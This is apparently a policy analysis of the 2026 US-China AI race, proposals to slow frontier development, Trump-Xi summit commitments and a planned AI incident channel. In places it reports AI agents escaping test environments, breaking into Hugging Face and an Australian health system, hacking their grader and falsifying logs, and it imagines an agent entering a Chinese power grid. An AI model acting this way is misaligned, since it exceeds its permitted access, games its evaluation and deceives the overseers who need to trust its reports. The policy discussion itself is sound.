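If AI systems did most of the work of AI research and progress became ten times as fast, the capability gap would widen even if China stayed seven months behind. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, seven months of progress is about eight points. At ten times that rate, it would be 82 points, or about four times the progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

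The lag could also grow, because a country with more chips can run more AI models as researchers and more experiments. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't do all their work in parallel. If China started seven months behind and copied nothing, after a year it would need nearly 18 more months at its own pace to reach the level the US had reached by then.

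Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the first stage of this has begun. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reported that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July warning of a "real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI.

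There is much less evidence that faster research is leaving China behind. The gap on the ECI narrowed between January and July. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind in November, but gaps often widen when one side has just released a model. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research and copy some of what American developers discover. Stronger evidence would be several consecutive Chinese releases, each trailing by more than the one before.

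### If firms need ten years to catch up with the models

If models keep improving but firms take a decade to absorb what already exists, having each model seven months earlier would be a small advantage. For example, if American firms needed ten years to reorganise around a technology and Chinese firms needed nine, China would finish five months sooner despite starting seven months later.

This is close to the world that Ding describes in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the larger gains from industrial revolutions came from general-purpose technologies, which took decades to spread but eventually changed many industries. Many other accounts emphasize the profits a country made from dominating a new industry early, such as cotton or chemicals. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power partly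 because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts widely. A century later, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States made better use of computers across its economy.

Ding attributes the difference largely to "skill infrastructure", his term for the schools, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers. He gives less weight to brilliant inventors. For AI, the engineers would be people who can fit a model into an insurer's claims system or a factory's maintenance schedule. His theory doesn't automatically favour China, which has been slow to spread some earlier business technologies. It also rests on three industrial revolutions whose technologies couldn't do research or manage a project by themselves. If AI could redesign a firm's work, the firm might need fewer engineers to adopt it.

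Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave a current version of the argument that AI's effects will come slowly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast the effects follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its weaker performance on open-ended ones.

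The figures on business use are mixed. Just over 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI at all by June, which fits a slow transition. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so some customers are not waiting a decade to buy AI. Revenue does not show whether these customers have reorganised their work around AI, but the growth is hard to reconcile with a very slow start.

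Both thought experiments could come true at once. Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can test whether a program runs or a training method lowers the error. It is harder to measure how well a hospital is run. AI might therefore automate a good part of its own development years before most employers have changed how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. A lead could then quickly become important in hacking or mathematics while doing little for the wider economy.

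Computing power would matter in either case. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, enough to run about nine times as many AI workers if the models were equally good. If China spent half its compute on research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. The ratio would fall to 14 if four American companies each matched it. But Ding's point applies to AI workers too, since they are useful only to employers who know how to use them.

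### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei wants AI companies to "pace the frontier", which means improving capabilities more slowly without stopping training. He argues that safety work can't keep up at the present speed. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

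The size of that threat is his own forecast, but the misbehaviour is well documented, and not only at OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Amodei also has to show that extra time would help. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that one or two more years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) disagrees about how much time is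 needed and says that making the risk very small would take many years.

Amodei says that if Chinese developers took the lead, they would run safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. This year's break-ins make it hard to accept that American companies are being careful. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet imagines China's AI obeying its government. The objection only partly succeeds, because Amodei treats a loss of control in China and a Chinese victory as separate dangers.

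Amodei assumes that Chinese developers would keep going if the Americans slowed down. He concludes that democracies can slow by no more than their lead, and so should keep it "as large as possible", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that to do this he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation.

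Amodei puts China six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but hopes to gain a year or two. On those figures, the US lead would probably run out before the country had the time he wants. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei also proposes seeking one, but thinks a global pause is unlikely.

### Would China slow down as well?

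China might not keep advancing at full speed if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. They can distill American models, use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data and practice tasks for much less once these are a few months old. The article estimates that without this help China would be about twice as far behind.

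If American companies halved their pace for a year while China continued at full speed, they would give up six months of progress, and a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. But if the American slowdown also cut China's pace by a quarter, China would advance by nine months while the Americans advanced by six, leaving a four-month lead. Nobody knows how much an American slowdown would slow China, and the effect would disappear if China caught up and had no one left to follow.

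Delaying the public release of finished models might use up even less of the lead. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese developers six months, and American companies release each model six months later, those developers would get the material they copy six months later. However, Amodei worries most about AI that speeds up research inside the companies, which a later public release would not prevent. A delay could make matters worse by hiding the most capable systems from outside researchers.

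Slowing down may also lose less time than it seems, because haste causes setbacks. Parrack points out that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. He also thinks the companies need time to protect themselves against spies, since a seven-month lead is worth very little if China can steal the model.

### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian asked this question of people in Washington who told her the United States should get further ahead before it slows down. None had a clear answer. She concluded that the implied answer was "the larger, the better", and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. People who suspect China has a hidden advantage elsewhere will not be satisfied with any measured gap.

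She examines several of these supposed advantages and finds most of them irrelevant to a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese companies are reluctant to share their platforms' data. Her evidence doesn't prove that a six-month lead is safe, but it does mean that people who want a longer one need to explain how they would use the extra months.

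One could answer Qian by naming the safety work, estimating how long it takes and comparing that with the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this possible with a specific proposal. It calls for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. China's average lag on the ECI this year was 6.3 months, so by this rough comparison the United States could adopt the rule alone and still be ahead.

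### Gaining time and using it up

Another objection is that racing to extend a lead can use up the time the lead was meant to provide. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Whether these aims conflict depends on how the United States widens its lead.

Suppose that at today's pace American companies will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and Chinese companies in 31. The American companies could stop just short of that level and use their seven-month lead to work on safety. If they worked 50% faster, they would get there in 16 months and lead by 15. But Chinese companies would still get there in month 31, so the world would have no more time than before. It would have less if Chinese developers copied the faster progress and got there in month 27. Chip controls that delayed them until month 35 would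 add four months.

The measures Amodei recommends are mostly meant to slow China, so this objection weakens his essay less than it weakens the looser view that Qian heard in Washington. Moving quickly and then waiting also has some merit, because safety researchers would spend more of the available time with the models that worry them. This approach would require companies to recognise the dangerous level in advance and stop there, with competitors close behind.

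Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that a company in second place could still set a good example.

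Critics also question Anthropic's motive for proposing a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, which might have preserved its position. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). But the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's September proposal, and they had less to gain from preserving the companies' current ranking. Karpf's point is a better argument for giving governments control over the pace of AI development than for ignoring the danger.

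### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

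The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold. Other companies also aren't pausing. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day delay, which Lifland expects to achieve more if the company keeps it up while AI takes over AI research.

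| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
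| The same 60- to 90-day wait | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's group is very uncertain about these estimates, and the last two rows assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The contrast between the measures is more reliable than the exact figures. A waiting period slows the process in which each model helps build the next, so its effects add up, whereas starting one training run late causes only a single delay.

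The extra weeks may still be worth more than two or three days of safety, because fixing security flaws reduces the chance of theft whether or not it changes any dates. But one company's voluntary delay is a poor model for national policy. Discussing earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

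### What each view implies for a summit

If Trump is right that the AI race has a finish line, the American government should refuse to sell China the best American chips at almost any price, and should accept limits on its own companies only if it can check that China is keeping to the same limits. China would have good reason to reject a deal that kept it behind the United States. But both governments would want to prevent false alarms, because a rumour that the other side was about to win could start a conflict.

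A government that agreed with Ding would care more about ordinary summit business such as tariffs, minerals and market access. It would still bargain over chips, since AI can't spread without the computing power to run it. It would lose relatively little from limits on training frontier models, because its firms would have years of work to do with existing models. It would probably gain more from training engineers at home than from any agreement the presidents could sign in Miami.

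The most useful concession for a US government that wants time would be for China to slow down too. If the United States alone waits 90 days, it gives up as much as three months of its lead, but if both countries wait, each gains the time and the lead stays the same. Verifying that both have slowed down would be hard because, as The New Indian Express notes, a data centre training a successor model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

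Amodei wants the United States to gain time by seeking China's cooperation on safety while holding firm on export controls, but these two approaches may also work against each other. The Global Times called his September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the KU Leuven model, a country that is behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. If that is right, American negotiators might gain more time by showing their Chinese counterparts what went wrong at Hugging Face than by tightening the controls again.

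## What a summit can commit two governments to

Trump and Xi have met three times this year. Their agreements on AI range from a commitment that both governments published to a remark Trump's Treasury secretary made on television. How much such promises constrain a government depends partly on their form and partly on whether they are specific enough for anyone to notice a breach.

### From a remark to a treaty

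The table lists the main forms from weakest to strongest. A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting.

| Form | What it is | Whom it commits | How a government can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's remark | One side's description, in a speech or interview | At most the speaker's own government | Stop mentioning it |
| Separate readouts | Two accounts with different content | Each government to its own words | Point to its own version |
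| Matching readouts | Two accounts that contain the same promise | Both, politically | Stop acting on it, though denying it is hard |
| Joint statement | One text that both sides negotiated | Both, politically, to the same words | Reinterpret or repudiate it in public |
| Memorandum of understanding | A signed text, often with named duties and contacts | Both, usually without legal force | Suspend the work or give notice |
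| Treaty | A signed text that each side approves under its own law | Both, under international law | Withdraw under the exit clause, or break the law |

A document's legal force depends on whether the governments meant to create legal obligations, not on its title, so a memorandum can be binding if they write it that way. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. He can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but his successor can usually end those just as easily. Treaties can end too, as when the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, six months after giving Russia formal notice.

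An unsigned promise can change behaviour if it is specific. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama said that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise appeared only in each government's own account of the visit. Chinese hacking of American companies fell over the following year, although the decline had begun before the summit. When American officials later accused China of starting again, they could cite the specific commitment it had broken.

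A signed agreement also does not guarantee that the two sides will keep talking. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and Beijing cancelled meetings under a maritime safety agreement that the two countries' defence chiefs had signed in 1998.

### Geneva, Beijing and New York

No AI outcome so far has gone beyond matching readouts.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Form |
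|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | An exchange of views | Separate readouts |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | New government talks on AI | Mainly a Chinese announcement |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | First exchange under Trump | One sentence in a Chinese report |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Matching readouts |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and undefined "guardrails" | American remarks and a more general Chinese readout |

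The Geneva talks followed a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden in California six months earlier. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. By their own accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides set no date for a second round, and none took place while Biden was president. His one substantive understanding with Xi on AI, about human control of nuclear weapons, came from a summit in Lima that November.

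Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing this May. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but the White House's statement focused on trade. TRT Haber's *Trump'ın Çin ziyaretinde mutabakata varılan ekonomik başlıklar açıklandı* lists the statement's contents, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but nothing on AI. In July the two governments had still announced few details of the talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

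Some former American officials wanted the talks to go ahead even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said at an Asia Society event that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. China presumably has reason to attend to learn the same things about the United States. That makes talks easier to start, but it also makes regular meetings poor evidence that the two sides are nearing a deal.

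The first exchange came on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit, when Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI only in a single sentence at the end. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the exchange the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

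### Washington

The New York talks were more substantive than Xinhua's sentence suggests. Bessent used them to prepare the channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The presidents approved the channel that week.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published late on 25 September, announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange "by November 2026" and the incident channel, as quoted by The Korea Times. China's foreign ministry included the same three items in an eight-point consensus the next day, according to Mint. This is the firmest AI commitment of the year because neither government can plausibly deny having made it.

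The AI promise was modest, however. At the same summit, the two sides agreed on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China committed to importing at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. On AI, they promised only to talk and to set up an emergency line. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would have to tell the other. Only the deadline for the next exchange was easy for an outsider to check.

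The Chinese account also mentioned a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between the two militaries. CBS News reported that the two sides had agreed to sign it, which is a weaker commitment than signing. A memorandum would be a stronger form of agreement than anything they have produced on AI, but this one covers military crises in general.

### Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The AI outcome was weaker in form than the one in Washington, although Trump and Bessent made it sound stronger.

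Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The White House doesn't appear to have published a fact sheet on Shenzhen.

China's readout contains a related but much broader sentence, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That was Xi's own proposal, and the sentence doesn't mention weapons. On another subject, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did report an agreement, saying "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action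 plan for a stable relationship. Drafters choose such words carefully, so the difference suggests that Beijing did not want to present human control as a settled commitment, at least not yet.

The presidents could have put more in writing if they had wanted to. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that on the same day they and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", in which they also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Diplomats have had decades to get used to that sentence about nuclear war, which dates from the 1980s, but they have no equally familiar sentence for AI.

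Trump's "guardrails" are vaguer still. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the White House the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

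These phrases could describe anything from a shared list of tests to a law. Trump also described the guardrails as something he and Xi were "going to do". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Neither government seems to have supplied any since, so for now the guardrails are a stated intention to negotiate.

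### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange promised in Washington took place. The two governments had set it for 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving and an unusual date for American officials, and were preparing it within their trade consultations, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

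Washington could argue that the Shenzhen summit itself met the deadline. In September The Korea Times took the White House's reference to a November exchange to mean that summit, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents talked for an hour and also covered farm exports, Taiwan and Iran, so they can't have shared much about testing.

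A delay of a few weeks would matter little, but a longer silence would be more worrying, because the Geneva talks lapsed without either government announcing it.

### One technology, two names

The American fact sheet and the Chinese consensus differ most visibly over what to call the technology. The White House announced that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

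China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint quoted the ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus as the technology develops. China would not need to seek consensus on a term it had already agreed to. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi still used the term "artificial intelligence".

The disagreement has done no harm so far, because everyone knows what the dialogue and the channel are about, but it could cause trouble in a more demanding text. Suppose the two governments signed a memorandum requiring a person to approve certain actions by "super intelligence". As American officials now use the term, the rule would cover any AI, including a simple program that picks out targets for a drone. Researchers use the term for something that doesn't exist yet, and a government that wanted to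 escape the rule could claim it had meant their definition. The term "applicable technologies" makes the problem worse, because neither government has explained which technologies it covers.

If the English and Chinese texts use different terms for AI, the negotiators could add a sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing, or include a definition based on what a system does. Trump would keep his preferred name in the English version, and Xi could use the ordinary Chinese term.

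### What Trump and Xi want

At APEC, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". That same week, he promised joint regulation with Xi.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trump objects to international rules that other countries could impose on American companies. A deal between two governments leaves him a veto, and he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

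Joint guardrails are harder to reconcile with what he told reporters in September, that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI and was "not looking to open it up", because the United States was ahead. The two governments could exchange warnings or general testing methods without disclosing much, but either would need to see more to check that the other was obeying a rule.

Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" in September but changed his mind within two months, and he could change it back. KJZZ noted that he announced the guardrails amid growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. His administration has also reached a safety accord with American AI companies. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US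 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. American negotiators could offer these measures as a model, but the accord places no obligation on China.

Xi has been more consistent, partly because his language is more general. Besides human control, he called in Washington for joint work against AI's misuse and for the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", in The Korea Times' paraphrase. He did not mention chips, but the phrase about guarding seems to allude to American export controls.

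China also still wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September while promising to keep talking to Washington, Xinhua reported. In November, after the United States signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine countries, his colleague Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). If the two leading AI powers wrote rules for themselves, the developing countries China is courting could see that as exclusive too. Beijing may therefore prefer principles it can later take to the UN.

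The two leaders agree most on commitments that require the least sacrifice. Neither wants to lose control of AI or see criminals use it, and each can promise to prevent both without giving anything up. They would find it much harder to accept a rule that delayed a profitable model or let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### Who negotiates, and what could undo the results

Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, whereas diplomats and national security officials conducted the Geneva talks. Both men have direct access to their presidents and can bargain across subjects, for example by offering tariff cuts in return for concessions on AI. But a dispute over soybeans or magnets could stop the AI talks. Neither man has staff whose job is to test frontier models.

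Bessent doesn't control all the American agencies involved either. The Commerce Department issues chip export licences and houses CAISI, the centre that tests AI models. The department's head, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the differences and said that everyone follows the president's instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He would still need the Commerce Department to carry out any promise about testing.

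A wider breakdown in relations is probably the greatest threat to what the two sides have agreed. Guo described the AI dialogue as part of building a stable relationship, which implies that the dialogue could suffer if the relationship did. A crisis over Taiwan could have the same effect as in 2022, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

This autumn's evidence is fairly encouraging, though. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the new rule on renting chips had come out three days earlier, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

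Much of this goodwill is personal. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." His term ends in January 2029, and his successor could abandon an interview remark or a readout without any formal step. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the stability more durable. That seems right, but only if officials meet between summits, which makes the uncertainty about the November exchange more important.

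Congress can take away what a president might offer in return, as the pending chip bills would, though it can't cancel a readout. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could also bring pressure for stricter limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Such a law would go far beyond Trump's moderate regulations, and he would almost certainly veto it.

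### What to expect in Miami

The G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two are expected to hold a separate meeting, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

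That meeting may well overshadow the rest of the summit. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had already hollowed out the G20 agenda.

Trade will probably come first. The presidents still have to complete the tariff cuts they discussed in Washington and decide what happens to the truce. Bessent told CNBC that he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

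The two governments could use the summit to continue their unfinished work on AI by defining the guardrails, reporting on the November exchange or setting a date for another one. They could also finish the action plan and the military memorandum, either of which might include AI. With nine days to go and no published draft, a detailed agreement on AI is unlikely, and another pair of matching readouts is more plausible.

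Even publishing the same sentence about human involvement in military decisions could be an improvement on Shenzhen, because it would turn Bessent's television remark into a commitment by both governments. Neither would have to concede much, since Xi already calls for human control in general terms and Bessent has announced the military version. If China's readout again leaves out the military part, there will be reason to doubt that the two presidents agreed on as much as Bessent said.

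## A channel for reporting AI incidents

In Washington, the United States and China promised an incident channel in only one sentence. In the White House text quoted by The Korea Times, they "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version is almost identical, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The channel does not yet appear ready to use. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Neither government appears to have said which office will handle messages on each side, how quickly it must answer or what a warning must contain. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the two governments were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn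 the other of serious AI incidents.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observed that China had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the AI dialogue. Many of the detailed proposals therefore come from American researchers.

### What counts as an incident

The most careful definition of an AI incident comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy institute, wrote before the September agreement. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

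Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest other tests for when to use the channel. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies each test to four hypothetical events.

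| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's test | Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a power company's network, reads some files and leaves | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response has to be large |
| Criminals steal a frontier model's weights | No | Not until someone uses them | Probably |
| Trading software causes a market crash | No | Yes | Perhaps |

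Chan's test would keep the line free for emergencies, but it misses the first event, which could be the most dangerous between two rivals. An intruder who only reads files in a power company's network may be preparing to cut the power later. A better threshold would consider the target as well as the damage, so any unauthorised entry into a power grid or military network would count.

### Who answers, and how quickly

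Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with technical help from CAISI. In China, they would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. The choice of agencies matters because the two countries sent mismatched delegations to Geneva in 2024, with mainly technical experts from the United States and political and foreign policy officials from China, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

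Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents instead, because automated exchanges of cyberattacks could escalate before people could step in. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The existing defence telephone link is too slow for that because, as Elmgren and Koh point out, a call requires 48 hours' notice. They prefer civilian offices because political disputes often interrupt military contacts.

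A fast line between the two capitals is of little use if the government that should report an incident doesn't know about it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health system and came close to private medical records. OpenAI didn't discover this until August and told Australia in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. Because of the late discovery, even an instant line would have carried no warning for the first two months.

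Many proposals borrow their model from arms control. In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages around the clock about each government's own treaty obligations. The main difference with AI is that private companies hold the facts about incidents. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) argues that copying those centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. Triolo likewise told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

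Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak but would set up the line anyway, because negotiating it takes time and the risks are growing quickly. That is reasonable as long as domestic reporting rules follow. Until they do, the White House will often learn of a break-in by an American AI agent from the company's press release or from the victim.

### An American agent in a Chinese power company

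Christopher LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, The Straits Times reported. He noted that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of its test environment and, without orders from anyone, enters the network of a Chinese power company.

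OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they broke into Hugging Face. They had escaped from a closed test environment to look for help online and found the answer to the test on Hugging Face's systems, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Hugging Face reported the attack, and days later OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

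The Chinese power company would see unfamiliar connections, perhaps from servers at an American cloud company, and someone using an employee's password to move from machine to machine. None of this would reveal a motive. Attackers from any country can rent American servers, and great speed suggests only automation, which many human hackers now use. The falsified logs would make espionage seem more likely, because spies try to hide what they have done.

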